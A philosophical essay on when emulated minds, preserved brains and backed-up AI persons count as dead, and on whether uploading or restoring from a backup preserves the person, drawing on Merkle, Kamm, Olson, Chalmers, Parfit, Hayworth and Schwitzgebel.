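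In *Reversibility and death*, Lamb (1992) replied that doctors are right to regard death as irreversible and that ordinary people see it the same way. Another reply, *The Irreversibility of Death*, treats "irreversible" as an ethical term, so a donor can be irreversibly dead even though doctors still have the means to resuscitate him. This makes sense of what hospitals do, but whether someone is dead then depends partly on an ethical judgement.

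If death instead depends on what technology is available, the results are strange. *The Problematic Role of “Irreversibility” in the Definition of Death* describes two men in the same physical condition, one dead because he is in a poor hospital and the other alive because he is in a well-equipped one. It also describes a hypothetical case of frozen patients on their way to a clinic that can revive them. When the last technicians who know the procedure die before the patients arrive, the patients go from alive to dead, although nothing has happened to their bodies. Counting all future technology as well would avoid this, but then nobody today could tell which frozen people were dead.

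The paper therefore defends a test, based on Lawrence Becker's work, that counts someone as dead if her body can't restart itself. By this test, a sailor who washes ashore and starts breathing again unaided was never dead, but a drowned man whom paramedics revive was dead and has come back, as thousands of people do every day. People in freezers are dead too, even if somebody will one day revive them.

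This test works badly for emulations. Suppose an operator pauses two of them overnight. She sets a timer to resume one at nine o'clock and plans to resume the other by hand at the same time. Their saved states are equally intact and both wake at nine, so it would be odd if only one had died. Becker's defenders could reply that the timer is not part of the emulation, so both were dead. But then an emulation waiting its turn on a shared processor is also dead, which again implies ten thousand deaths a second.

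### When the information is gone

People who want doctors to freeze them after death have a particular interest in a definition of death that doesn't change with each medical advance. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who has written in support of the practice, proposed one called information-theoretic death. Someone is dead in this sense when the structures that held her memories and personality are so damaged that nobody could work out what they were, even in principle. The damage must be more like burning a letter and stirring the ashes than tearing it up, since someone could still piece a torn letter together and read it.

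More's test is nearly the same. He calls a person "theoretically dead" when this information is beyond recovery, and "permanently dead" when nobody will ever return her to consciousness, whatever the reason.

Doctors can't apply Merkle's definition to a damaged brain with much confidence, because nobody knows exactly how brains store memories or how much decay the memories could survive. The definition is easier to apply to an emulation. An operator can calculate a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file, when she saves the state, and calculate it again years later. If the two numbers match, the file is almost certainly intact.

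But an intact file may still be useless. Suppose the operator encrypts the saved state with a 256-bit key and then loses the key. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, far too many for any computer to try. The mind is still there in principle, but in practice nobody will ever run it again. Gilmore describes a similar case, in which a dried water bear sits on a rock in deep space. Once the stars around it explode, their radiation is certain to destroy the animal before anything could revive it. Until the radiation arrives, the water bear is in the same condition as before, so it presumably hasn't died. Someone could say the same about the woman in the encrypted file, but that would not comfort her family.

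### Why permanence does the harm

On the deprivation account, which measures death's harm by the good life it takes away, storing a mind and never running it again is as bad as deleting it. An emulated woman with forty good years ahead loses all of them if the operator deletes her only saved state. She loses the same forty years if he archives it perfectly for a million years and nobody ever runs it, because her experiences are identical in both cases.

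Permanence would make a poor definition of death, though. Whether a woman paused today will ever wake may depend on what somebody decides in a hundred years. If death is defined as permanent, that future decision settles whether she is dead now. *The Problematic Role of "Irreversibility" in the Definition of Death* rejects this as backward causation, but accepts that later events can settle whether a battle was the beginning of a world war. The harm of a pause is more like the battle case, because the pause is the same event whatever follows, and later events settle whether it interrupted her life or ended it.

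So whether she is dead is a separate question from how much she has lost. An intact saved state is a good reason to say she isn't dead, but it doesn't reduce her loss unless someone runs it.

*Death, unity, and the brain* also objects that permanence can be self-fulfilling. If doctors decide not to restart a patient's heart, they make it much more likely that the heart will stay stopped, as they judged it would. More noticed a related problem, which is that a bystander can treat it as a plain fact that a patient will or won't come back, but a doctor who could revive him can't, because the answer depends on what she decides. The manager of an archive of emulations is in the same position as the doctor. He might argue that nobody will ever restart these people, so they are as good as dead and he needn't spend money on restarting them. But if he has the money and equipment, they are as good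 as dead only because he won't use them.

It can also be hard to say which event did the harm. Gilmore describes a dried water bear that somebody drops and shatters before it can revive. Similarly, an operator might pause an emulated man on Friday, meaning to resume him on Monday, only for a fire to destroy the disk on Sunday. The fire deprives him of the forty years he would otherwise have had. But if the operator had never intended to resume him and nobody else would have done so, the fire deprives him of nothing, because he had already lost those years when the operator paused him.

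### The chance of a restart

When somebody pauses an emulation, usually nobody can be certain whether it will run again. We can still estimate how much it stands to lose on average. Let *F* be the value of its future, *D* the cost of the delay if it does restart, and *p* the chance that it restarts:

**Expected loss = (1 − *p*)*F* + *pD***

If the emulation never restarts, it loses *F*. If it does restart, it loses only *D*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *F* is 40 units and *D* is 2. With a 95% chance of a restart, the expected loss is

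**0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.9 units**

and with a 10% chance it is

**0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 2 = 36.2 units.**

An emulation loses 2 units if it wakes and 40 if it doesn't, and the average of 3.9 is useful mainly for deciding whether to take the risk. With these numbers, the chance of a restart has to be at least about 53% for the expected loss from a pause to be half the loss from deletion or less. Somebody with a terminal scanning fault might gladly accept a 10% chance of a restart, but for a healthy emulation, a pause with those odds would be nearly as bad as death.

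The risk of losing a saved state also grows the longer it is stored. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that the archive burns down, goes bankrupt or loses its keys. The chance that the state survives a century is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even if everyone intends to resume the woman after a hundred years, and the delay still deprives her of only 2 units, her expected loss is about 26 units.

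The loss from delay, *D*, differs from what a human patient loses in a long coma. A man who wakes after ten years has aged ten years and has ten fewer left, whereas an emulation that doesn't age resumes with all forty of its remaining years. Its mind is also exactly as it was, so on the time-relative interest account, which discounts the harm when someone is only weakly connected to her future, the pause doesn't weaken the connection.

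A paused mind does lose things that happen at a particular time. A woman paused for ten years may miss her sister's wedding and her son's childhood. Her biological friends grow older without her, her professional knowledge goes out of date, and someone else may finish her research. Setting *D* at 2 means all this makes her life worse by as much as losing two good years. *D* would be close to zero for a weekend's pause, but 2 seems far too low for a pause of two centuries, after which everyone she loved might be dead.

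The delay could also be good for her, making *D* negative, if her friends pause with her or she wakes in a kinder society. But if a trust fund pays for her computer only until a fixed date, she also loses a year of life for each year on pause, and *D* has to include that loss.

### Limbo Man

The philosopher Frances Kamm thinks death is also bad for a reason the deprivation account leaves out. In *Morality, Mortality* (1993), she imagines a man who has only a fixed amount of good life left. He could live it straight through, or he could fall unconscious for a long time and live the rest afterwards. This Limbo Man prefers the second option because it postpones the time when he will be "all over". He gets the same amount of good life either way, so deprivation can't explain his preference. Kamm concludes that it is bad for a person's life to be completely over, even apart from the good things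 that person misses.

Emulation would give Limbo Man what he wants. If he could pay for forty more years of computing, an operator could run him for one year in every hundred, and he would last about 4,000 years. He would be unconscious between runs, but his life would not be over, because more of it would be still to come.

That depends on the operator continuing to restart him. If nobody restarts him after his tenth year, his life was over when that year ended, even if his saved state remains undamaged in the archive for another 3,000 years. On Kamm's view, being stored for ever is worse for him than the deprivation account implies, because he is all over as well as losing thirty good years.

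Limbo Man probably doesn't gain much even if the operator is reliable. Suppose an emulated woman learns at breakfast that an operator paused her for a hundred years during the night, along with everyone she knows. Her life will now end a century later than it would have, but she still has forty years to live, as she did when she went to bed. She probably wouldn't feel she had gained anything. This suggests that people who want to put off the end of their lives usually want more life before it, not just a later date.

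Kamm's defenders can say that the woman is looking back on her gap, whereas Limbo Man's gaps are still ahead of him. He wants to have a future for as long as possible. If people can benefit from having a desire fulfilled without noticing, the gaps may do him some good. But they only postpone the end, and when his fortieth year runs out, he is all over, just as he would have been without them.

### Running a mind very slowly

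An operator could also slow an emulation down without stopping it. If an emulated woman runs a million times slower than normal, one second of her experience takes nearly twelve days, and she needs about three and a half days to become aware of a doorbell. She notices nothing odd if the doorbell slows down too.

Resurrectionists and anti-resurrectionists would not disagree about this case, because her thinking has certainly not stopped. But if the computer lasts for a century, she will have about 53 minutes of experience. She loses almost all of her forty years, although nobody has paused or deleted her, and she couldn't have a conversation with anyone running at normal speed. If the operator instead ran another woman normally for one day each year and paused her for the rest, she would have a hundred days of life in the same century.

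A company could therefore keep a promise never to switch off its customers and still deprive them of nearly everything. To protect them, a contract would have to specify how much experience they get and by when.

### Patients whom nobody may switch off

In MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?*, Michael Cook quotes Sandberg's worry about incurable emulated "patients" whom nobody is allowed to shut down, and asks whether emulations might also demand a right to be run from time to time. He finds such puzzles absurd and thinks they cast doubt on the idea that our respect for beings should depend on how conscious they are.

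The worry is less absurd once we ask whether pausing a patient counts as pulling the plug. If it does, the hospital has to keep running him even if he is in constant misery, but if only deletion counts, the hospital may pause all its patients and forget about them. A rule taken from ordinary medicine doesn't settle which reading to choose.

It is more useful to work out what each option does for the patient. Suppose a faulty scan has left a man so miserable that each year counts as minus one unit. There is a 5% chance that somebody will find a cure within ten years, and a cure would give him forty good years. If the hospital runs him in the meantime and deletes him if the search fails, his prospects are worth

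**−10 + 0.05 × 40 = −8 units.**

If it deletes him now, he gets nothing further, good or bad. If it pauses him and resumes him only when there is a cure, again with a delay cost of 2 units, his prospects are worth

**0.05 × (40 − 2) = 1.9 units.**

So pausing is the best of the three for him even at poor odds, as long as nobody resumes him without a cure. It also removes most of the expense that worried Sandberg, since storing a file costs far less than running a brain.

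However, the 5% depends on somebody looking for a cure and remembering to check the archive. A right to be run from time to time would be cruel to this man, but a right to have a doctor review his case every few years would help him. More proposed that people in storage keep some rights, including protection against being killed and some control over their money through agents. If the man appointed an agent before his pause, she could pay for research into his fault and insist on a restart once the research succeeded. He could also tell her how low his chances would have to fall before she let the hospital delete him.

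## Whether a scanned or restored mind is the same person

When the hospital resumes the man with the scanning fault, the cure helps him only if he is the one who wakes, rather than a new person with his memories. Few people would worry about this after a weekend's pause. A destructive scan is more troubling, because technicians slice up a dying woman's brain, and then someone wakes in a computer convinced that she is that woman.

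She could be wrong about that, even if she is like the patient in every way. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and thinks and feels just as he does. If somebody kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is still dead. So it is not enough for the dying woman that someone exactly like her wakes up. She must be that person or, if Derek Parfit is right that identity itself doesn't matter, at least be related to that person in whatever way does matter.

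In *From Carbon to Silicon*, Taveira (2025) describes a patient who has hours to live after a car crash and must choose between two procedures. In procedure A, doctors scan her brain and run the emulation on a supercomputer, which controls a new body without a brain. In procedure B, they transplant her own brain into such a body, which is dangerous. Suppose also that the scan destroys her brain but always produces a perfect emulation, and that half of transplant patients die. Which procedure she should choose depends on what sort of thing she is.

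### People as animals

According to animalism, she is a human animal. Olson argues in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that when she looks in a mirror, she sees an animal that has her size, weight and temperature and does everything she does. In his best-known argument, from earlier work, he reasons that this animal has a healthy human brain, so it presumably thinks. If she were something other than the animal, two thinkers would be sitting in her chair, and she couldn't tell which of them she was.

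Sending information about an animal does not move the animal. Olson's broader principle is that a material thing can replace all its parts over time, as our bodies largely do, but not all at once. A scanner may leave the woman unharmed, injure her or destroy her, but in each case the animal stays on the table. Procedure A therefore kills her, and the person who wakes up is someone else.

Animalism has more trouble with procedure B. A brain is one organ among many, so surgeons who remove it seem to leave the animal behind, just as they would if they removed the liver. This implies that the person who wakes in the new body is not the patient, even though she remembers the patient's childhood, loves the patient's children and thinks with the patient's brain. Some animalists accept this, but most other people find it very hard to believe, and it is a common reason for rejecting animalism.

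### Keeping the same brain

Jeff McMahan avoids this result. In *The Ethics of Killing* he argues that each of us is a mind, and that a mind continues only as long as enough of its brain survives and can still produce consciousness. The woman should therefore choose the transplant, even though it works only half the time, because the scan gives her no chance of surviving.

There is a good argument that a person's survival depends on their brain, and Bernard Williams made a version of it in 1970. If a doctor told you that a disease would wipe out your memories and change your character, and that you would be in agony afterwards, you would probably dread the agony as well as the disease. If you are right to dread the agony, you will still exist after your memories are gone, and the obvious thing that remains is your brain.

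The main objection to the same-brain view is that it makes life and death depend on a difference nobody could notice. Suppose a machine swapped the woman's brain overnight for an exact duplicate made of new matter. On this view, whoever woke up would be a new person, only a few hours old, but neither she nor her family could tell from anything she thought or did. Defenders can reply that if a thief replaced a painting with a perfect forgery, the museum might not notice, but the original would still be gone.

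### Psychological continuity

On the psychological continuity view, a later person is the same as an earlier one if overlapping chains of memories, character traits and intentions link them, and the later states depend on the earlier ones. The reasoning is that the woman's brain matters only because it carries these states, so if a scanner can carry them to a computer, she doesn't need the brain. For example, the emulated woman remembers the crash because the patient lived through it. On this view, the patient should choose procedure A, which preserves these links every time.

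Olson objects that, on this view, nothing could distinguish a person from a perfect replica. He imagines that a British society and an Austrian one each own a copy of a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before he died in 1951. The British want to question a replica, to spare Wittgenstein himself an experience they fear would be traumatic. The Austrians want the real Wittgenstein, to attract foreign visitors. But both societies would have to do exactly the same thing, which is to run the scan on a computer.

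A defender could accept that the British can't get a mere replica, and that they should treat the man in their computer as kindly as they would treat Wittgenstein. But if both societies go ahead, there are two such men, and Wittgenstein can't be both of them.

A single emulation causes the same trouble if the scan leaves the brain unharmed. Chalmers calls the two people who result BioDave, who has Dave's original body, and DigiDave, who runs on the computer. From this case he builds an argument that uploading is death:

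1. After a nondestructive scan, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave after a nondestructive scan, he is not Dave after a destructive one.
3. So after a destructive scan, DigiDave is not Dave.

The first premise is plausible because BioDave seems to have the better claim to Dave's house and friends. The second is plausible because the computer runs the same emulation either way, and what happens to a brain in another room shouldn't affect who the emulation is.

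One reply is that a person continues as whoever is most closely connected to him afterwards. If BioDave exists, he is Dave; otherwise DigiDave is. But then whether DigiDave is Dave may depend on whether a technician destroyed the brain. A stricter rule is that a person survives only when there is a single candidate. Olson points out that if Martians secretly scanned him and ran an emulation, there would be two candidates. Under this rule he would cease to exist, although nothing had touched him, and a new person would have his body.

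Olson thinks the best option for believers in uploading is to treat people as extended in time, as railway lines are in space. Two lines can share a track for part of the way and then separate. Similarly, BioDave and DigiDave could be two people who shared a single body until the scan. That removes the contradiction but leaves open which stretches of life belong to the same person. Olson suggests that two stretches do only if the person in the earlier one has a selfish reason to care about what happens in the later one.

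### Parfit and what matters in survival

Parfit thought that we could ask what someone has reason to care about without first settling questions of identity. In *Reasons and Persons* he imagines that surgeons divide his brain and put each half into a new body. Both patients wake with his memories and character. If only one half had survived, he would have lived on as that patient. He can't be both, and nothing favours one over the other, so strictly speaking he is neither. But it would be strange to call the operation as bad as death when the only difference from the case where he lives on is that the other half survived too. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, whatever causes it, and not identity.

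If Parfit is right, the dying woman needn't know whether she will be the person in the computer. Procedure A gives her what matters, so it is about as good as surviving. This is less comforting than it sounds, because Parfit thought ordinary survival involves nothing deeper either. But he welcomed the conclusion and said it made his own death seem less bad.

Olson tests the idea by imagining that he has been kidnapped. The kidnappers will scan his brain without damaging it, run the emulation, and then torture either the man with his body or the emulated man. They let him choose which. If he is related to both men in the way that matters, he should be indifferent. But he would far rather they tortured the emulated man.

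The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who campaigns for brain preservation, takes the opposite view of a milder case in *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010). He imagines a researcher who will copy a man named John, molecule for molecule, and then prick one of the two Johns with a pin. Before the copying, John reasons that it makes no difference which one is pricked. Afterwards the researcher picks John A, who is frightened, while John B is visibly relieved. Hayworth takes this as proof that people are illogical about the self.

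That conclusion is too quick, because the two Johns have separate experiences once both are awake. In ten minutes, only John A will remember having been threatened, so he has some reason to care more about his own future self than about John B's. The real disagreement is about the choice beforehand, when Hayworth's John is indifferent and Olson prefers a future in his own body. Olson concedes that he might be wrong about his own interests. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the other future is worthless, and the dying woman can no longer have a future in her own body.

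### Stopping a brain and restarting a computer

Surgeons can already stop and restart the activity of a human brain. To repair a dangerous bulge in an artery deep inside the brain, they may cool the patient to 10°C and stop his heart for up to an hour. Hayworth points out that neurons no longer signal to one another at this temperature, yet hundreds of reports describe patients who went on to live high-functioning lives. Animalists, McMahan and believers in psychological continuity can agree that these patients survive, because the animal, the brain and the stored memories all last through the hour. Anyone who thinks a person ends whenever brain activity stops has to conclude that these patients died during surgery.

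The agreement does not extend to emulations, which are not animals and have no brains. An animalist might hold that an emulated woman is made of the hardware that runs her. Pausing her would then be harmless, but restoring her on a different computer would create someone new, even from a backup made an instant before the first computer failed. Moving her between machines in a data centre would also kill her. And since one processor can run ten emulations in turn, ten people would be made of the same chips.

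An animalist may do better to accept psychological continuity as the criterion of identity for emulations but not for humans. She could then believe that a scan kills the patient but a restore saves the emulation. The table shows what follows if she ties an emulation's identity to its hardware instead.

| | Emulation paused and resumed on the same machine | Emulation restored on a new machine from an up-to-date backup | Dying human destructively scanned |
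|---|---|---|---|
| Animalism | Survives, if hardware counts as the body | Someone new, if hardware counts as the body | Dies |
| Same brain | Survives, if hardware counts as the brain | Someone new, if hardware counts as the brain | Dies |
| Psychological continuity | Survives | Survives, if nobody else has an equal claim | Survives, if nobody else has an equal claim |
| Parfit | Keeps what matters | Keeps what matters | Keeps what matters, whether or not she is the same person |

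### Replacing a brain bit by bit

Chalmers also argues that uploading is survival, starting from a slower procedure. Doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same work, and after 100 months his brain has no biological parts left. Dave behaves as he always did and reports that he feels fine. It is hard to believe that any one month's replacement kills him. If 1% seems like a lot, the doctors could replace one neuron at a time, and people lose neurons naturally without dying. So Dave apparently survives the whole series.

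Chalmers also argues for this from the continuity of consciousness. If Dave stays awake, and replacing a few neurons doesn't interrupt his stream of consciousness, then a long series of such replacements doesn't interrupt it either. Someone whose consciousness has continued without a break is surely still there at the end. The doctors could then do the replacements faster, in hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit they would replace the whole brain at once, and it is hard to see why eliminating the last fraction of a second should determine whether Dave survives.

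A pessimist can answer that Dave survives because of the stages in between. We naturally call a ship the same ship if shipwrights replace its planks one by one, but not if they build a duplicate from new planks and burn the original. Chalmers considers this the pessimist's best reply. He leans towards thinking people would survive instant uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it. He would happily choose gradual replacement.

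Wiley and Koene (2016) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that it makes no sense to prefer replacing a brain gradually to scanning and copying it. They compare two imaginary procedures. In the first, doctors replace every neuron inside the skull with an artificial device at the same instant. In the second, they destroy and scan the brain and build an artificial one across the room. If the two artificial brains match atom for atom, the procedures seem to differ only in distance. Even inside the skull, each device sits 10 to 100 microns from the neuron it replaces. Over 86 billion neurons, that adds up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres, which makes a few metres across an operating theatre look trivial. Adding up the distances is not very persuasive, since a crowd of people who each take one step haven't made a long journey. Still, it would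 be odd if someone could survive a move of 100 microns but not one of three metres.

Wiley and Koene next compare instant replacement with slow replacement. Even slow replacement would require doctors to replace about 10,000 neurons a second to finish in 100 days, or about a million a second to finish in one day. If slow replacement saves the patient and instant replacement kills her, there must be either a speed above which she dies or a range of speeds at which she partly survives. Wiley and Koene find both ideas baffling, because the finished brain is identical at every speed and no measurement could reveal the difference. They conclude that gradual replacement and scanning either both preserve the person or both fail to, and they think both succeed.

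However, two brains can be identical and have different histories. Olson compares the Rosetta Stone with a perfect replica made today. No test on the stones could tell them apart, but only the original dates from the second century BC. Whether the person in the computer is the patient is also a question about the past, and the two procedures have different pasts. In gradual replacement, each new part joins a working brain and operates alongside the old parts, which never happens with a destructive scan. Someone could hold that people survive because of this overlap, without giving any importance to distance or speed.

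She would then have to explain how much overlap is enough. If doctors replaced the brain in two halves, one second apart, there would be a second of overlap, and it would be strange if the patient survived only because of that second. Preferring gradual replacement is not a fallacy, but anyone who does so has to accept a rather arbitrary boundary.

People who think scanning is death can also use Wiley and Koene's argument in reverse, to reject both procedures. Animalists, who think a person is an animal, have a particular reason to do so. If the devices sit in the patient's skull, she is an animal with an artificial brain, much as some patients have artificial hearts. If the devices pass all the work by radio to a computer across the room, the animal is still on the table, so on their view the patient has not moved to the computer.

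### Hayworth's memories and Gäb's minimal self

Hayworth thinks most people who reject uploading identify with the wrong part of themselves. He separates the "point of view self", which is whatever someone is experiencing at the moment, from the "memory self", which is everything learning has stored in the brain, including memories, skills and habits. Hayworth argues that very little in the point of view self is unique, even though it feels unmistakably one's own. If he and his friend John stood in the same corner of a room, they would see almost the same thing, and Hayworth's happiness is more like John's happiness than like his own sadness.

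Hayworth also describes patients who lose large parts of themselves without noticing. After a stroke on the right side of the brain, some people are no longer aware of anything to their left and don't feel that anything is missing. Brain damage left the musician Clive Wearing without memories of the events of his life, and he kept writing in his notebook that he had just become conscious for the first time. Yet he seemed normal while playing the piano. Hayworth concludes that we feel like particular people because we can call up our memories quickly, just as we seem to see everything in front of us sharply because we can move our eyes quickly. If the memory self makes us who we are, a scan that captures it is enough for us to survive.

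In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb (2023) cares about what Hayworth dismisses, which is whatever makes an experience someone's own. Gäb calls this the "minimal self". He imagines connecting your brain to his so that you see, think and feel precisely what he does. When he looks at a flower, you have an experience just like his, but each of you still has your own experience. He doesn't think the minimal self consists in his body, memories or character, because he can imagine having had different ones. To him, whether he would survive an upload depends on whether any of the later experiences would be his in this sense. He believes that this question has a definite answer and that nobody knows it.

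Hayworth's argument has a gap. Two people may have nearly the same experience, but they are still two people, and when one dies, the other's continued experience doesn't help him. Hayworth is prepared to accept that people who identify with their point of view are in some sense all the same self, so that personal death means nothing. A dying patient could believe this without being scanned, so it gives her no reason to want the procedure.

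Gäb's view also has a problem. If the minimal self depends on neither a brain nor memories, he has no obvious reason to think that his lasts through the night. He writes that he just knows it does, because he goes on having experiences that are his. But a new minimal self that woke with his memories would be equally sure, and so would an uploaded one. His doubts about uploading therefore apply just as well to sleep, which few people doubt they survive.

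He nevertheless suggests that a dying man should probably accept an upload, because he has nothing to lose. That is reasonable on the last day of someone's life, but Hayworth (2018), in *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*, wants hospitals to offer terminal patients brain preservation before then, for later scanning. Doctors would pump glutaraldehyde, a poisonous fixative, through the patient's blood vessels, which would kill him almost at once but hold the fine structure of his brain in place. They would then add a kind of antifreeze and store him at −130°C. Researchers have tried the method on whole rabbit and pig brains and found that it preserved the connections between neurons.

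Hayworth illustrates the plan with a patient who learns in 2030 that he has early Alzheimer's disease. He undergoes the procedure in 2032, before the worst of his decline, and technicians begin reviving him as an emulation in 2098. If Hayworth is right about the self, waiting would be dangerous for this man, because the disease is destroying the memories that the scan must capture. If the emulation would be someone else, he has given up years of life, some of them probably good, and gained nothing.

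### What philosophers and practitioners believe

Philosophers are more likely to think that people would die in uploading than that they would survive it. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. One question was whether "mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation)" is survival or death. About 54% accepted or leaned towards death, and about 27% towards survival. Opinion was much more evenly split on a question about a teletransporter, with 40% for death and 35% for survival.

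Doubts about consciousness may partly explain the difference. Some philosophers doubt that any computer could be conscious, but there is little reason to doubt that a teletransported traveller is, since he is still flesh and blood. If we assume that emulations are conscious, the teletransporter figures are probably the better guide to what philosophers think about identity.

Philosophers' answers also tend to follow their theories of personal identity. Chalmers reports that in a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 34% favoured a psychological view and 17% a biological one. Of those who favoured a psychological view, 67% thought that the teletransporter's passenger survives and 22% that he dies. Of those who favoured a biological view, 12% thought that he survives and 70% that he dies. Overall, more philosophers in 2009 thought that he survives (38%) than that he dies (31%). The later survey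 covered a broader group, so a difference between the two results may not mean that philosophers changed their minds.

People who work in biostasis, the preservation of bodies and brains for future revival, are much more hopeful. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 of them, found through a conference and the researchers' own professional networks, of whom 22 answered. Thirteen (59%) mostly or fully expected that an ideal emulation would be a real revival, with continuity of experience. Three more leaned that way (73% in total), five leaned or firmly inclined the other way, and one was unsure.

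McKenzie and colleagues warn that people who choose this field are likely to be optimists and that some have money or careers at stake. They also regret combining "mostly" and "fully" in one answer. They asked respondents about emulation as an option for themselves, but told anyone who would never want biostasis to imagine the answer of an acquaintance who had signed up for it, so some of the 22 answers may be guesses about other people. In a separate survey they cite, only about half of cryonicists, who support freezing people for later revival, thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

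Successful emulations might not settle the argument either, because an emulation would report having survived whether or not the patient had. One of the 22 practitioners noted that a faithful emulation of somebody enthusiastic about uploading would be enthusiastic too. Hayworth predicts that after the first few procedures people will find it silly to ask whether the patient is still the same person, and Chalmers similarly expects most people to accept that friends have survived gradual uploading. They may well be right about what people will believe, but that wouldn't show that the patient had survived.

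### Rescuing or destroying a preserved patient

Suppose a woman chose preservation in 2032 and technicians are ready to scan her brain in 2098. If psychological continuity is enough for survival and the preserved tissue still holds her memories, her biological death was reversible, and she has spent 66 years in much the same condition as a paused emulation. On Parfit's view, she may not strictly be the person who wakes, but she gets what she wanted from survival.

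If a person needs her own brain to survive, scanning it does her no good and may do her great harm. While her brain is stored intact, someone might still learn to repair it. Respondents to a survey by McKenzie and colleagues gave, on average, a 53% chance that machines able to rebuild tissue molecule by molecule would ever revive people preserved by 2025, compared with 62% for emulation. These estimates come from optimists. Chalmers finds it natural to compare waking a reactivated brain to waking someone from a long coma. Technicians who sliced up her brain to scan it would end the chance of reviving it, making her death permanent even though they meant to save her. The person who woke with her memories would be someone else.

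She has to leave instructions before the procedure, because nobody can ask her opinion in 2098. If she can't decide which view is right, she could tell the technicians to wait for a scanner that doesn't destroy the brain. They could then run the emulation and keep her brain for repair, though the archive might not last that long.

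## Restoring a mind from an old backup

An emulation keeps all its memories when an operator pauses and resumes it. If a fire destroys it and the operator restores it from its latest backup, it will probably lose some, because the backup is nearly always older than the fire. Sandberg calls this a partial death, and he told Live Science that such deaths "do not seem as bad". That is easy to accept if the backup is from last night, but harder if it is ten years old. Even with last night's backup, it is unclear whether anybody died.

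### Shriya's parachute accident

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya and her partner Alaleh, two conscious AI persons with robot bodies and humanlike minds. They aren't emulations of human brains, but backups work the same way for them. Once a year each pays for an expensive procedure that records her personality, values, skills, habits and memories. If an accident destroys her processors, somebody can buy a new body and install the record in it.

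In August, Shriya dies in a parachuting accident. A week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a backup made in March. She says it feels as if she fell asleep then and woke up in August. Alaleh tells her about the main events she missed, and she will have to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel compares this to Mario's "death" in the video game, where he loses some progress and goes back to a save point. He thinks it is so unlike ordinary death that it deserves another word, and suggests that this difference may be why Shriya was so willing to jump.

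Schwitzgebel then makes the backup older. If Shriya hadn't been able to afford one for ten years, the accident would replace a woman of thirty-five with her twenty-five-year-old self. If she had met Alaleh at thirty, Alaleh would be living with somebody who had never seen her before. If the last backup had been made when Shriya was five, a child would come home and would probably grow into a very different woman. He thinks this would be much more like death, and asks whether death is a matter of degree.

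The follow-up paper, *New in Draft*, presents this as a dilemma. We could keep treating death as all or nothing, but then many deaths would matter much less than we usually think. Or we could hold on to the idea that death matters a great deal, and accept that some endings are more deathlike than others.

His examples make a strong case that how much Shriya loses is a matter of degree, but they don't settle whether dying is also a matter of degree. The Shriya who jumped may be dead in all three cases, leaving a successor who is very like her in one and hardly like her in another. Or she may be alive in all three, with amnesia that ranges from minor to catastrophic.

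### Losing five months to amnesia

Suppose the restoration amounts to amnesia. Then Shriya lived through the spring and summer, and if she enjoyed them, her life went better for it, even though she can't remember them. She has lost the memories, the knitting, and whatever she and Alaleh built together after March. People sometimes lose months of memories after a head injury, and their families don't think they have died.

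In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit describes a milder case from his own life. He had taken sleeping pills that erased his memory of the last half hour before he fell asleep. During that half hour, he was connected to his past in the usual way but not to his future. If he solved a problem, he would wake without the solution, so he had to write it down as though for someone else. Yet few people would say that Parfit died when he fell asleep. The Shriya who jumps is in much the same position, except that she loses five months of memories instead of half an hour.

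Another argument compares two ways a technician could produce the restored mind. Suppose Shriya never jumps, but a technician undoes every change to her mind since March, one at a time, until it matches the backup exactly. This sounds like severe amnesia. He could have produced the same mind much faster by erasing her and installing the backup. If she survives the slow method, it would be odd if the fast one killed her. Someone who thinks the fast method kills her can say the slow one does too, but then it is hard to say which of the small changes she doesn't survive.

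Shriya's loss is more thorough than human amnesia, though. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new memories after brain surgery in 1953, practised tracing a star he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he believed he had never tried it before. Experiences we forget usually leave traces in our habits and moods, but nothing Shriya went through after March has left a trace in the woman who comes home. If she became more patient that summer, she is now as impatient as she was in March. The remaining traces are outside her, in Alaleh's memories and perhaps a half-finished scarf.

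### Losing a branch

The alternative is that somebody has died and a different but closely related person has taken her place. The best argument for this comes from Schwitzgebel, who gives it to the restored Shriya as a defence against a criminal charge. Suppose that somebody had installed the backup in a second body in March, right after it was made. There would have been two Shriyas that summer, each with her own friends and plans. When one of them died parachuting in August, the survivor would have been a different person who had been living elsewhere, not the dead woman with amnesia. The actual case differs only in that nobody installed the backup until August, and a five-month delay shouldn't mean that the woman who died has survived.

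A defender of the amnesia reading can answer that waiting does make a difference. In the actual case, nobody else was Shriya in July, so no one else has a claim to the past of the woman who wakes in August. But this answer implies that, as with Dave's upload, Shriya's survival can depend on what happens in another building.

The delay also makes the two women more alike. By August, the Shriya who started early has had five months of her own, in which she may have taken up the violin and quarrelled with her sister, so she and the parachutist have both changed since March. The Shriya who starts late is still as she was in March, so only the parachutist has changed. We might therefore reasonably think that the parachutist loses less if the backup stays in storage, without thinking that she survives in one case and dies in the other.

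Someone who believes that a branch has died can also argue from the direction of psychological continuity, which requires later states of mind to depend on earlier ones. The restored Shriya's mind depends on what Shriya was like in March, but not on anything she thought or felt in July. So no chain of dependence leads from Shriya in July to the woman who comes home, and the two are linked only through the past they share, as sisters are.

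However, this was also true of Parfit in his forgotten half hour, so anyone who relies on the missing chain alone has to say that he died every time he took the pill. They can avoid this by pointing out that Parfit woke with the same brain, whereas Shriya's processors were destroyed. But then survival depends on keeping the same brain or processors, and the five months hardly matter. On this view, Shriya would have died even if she had made a backup a second before she hit the ground.

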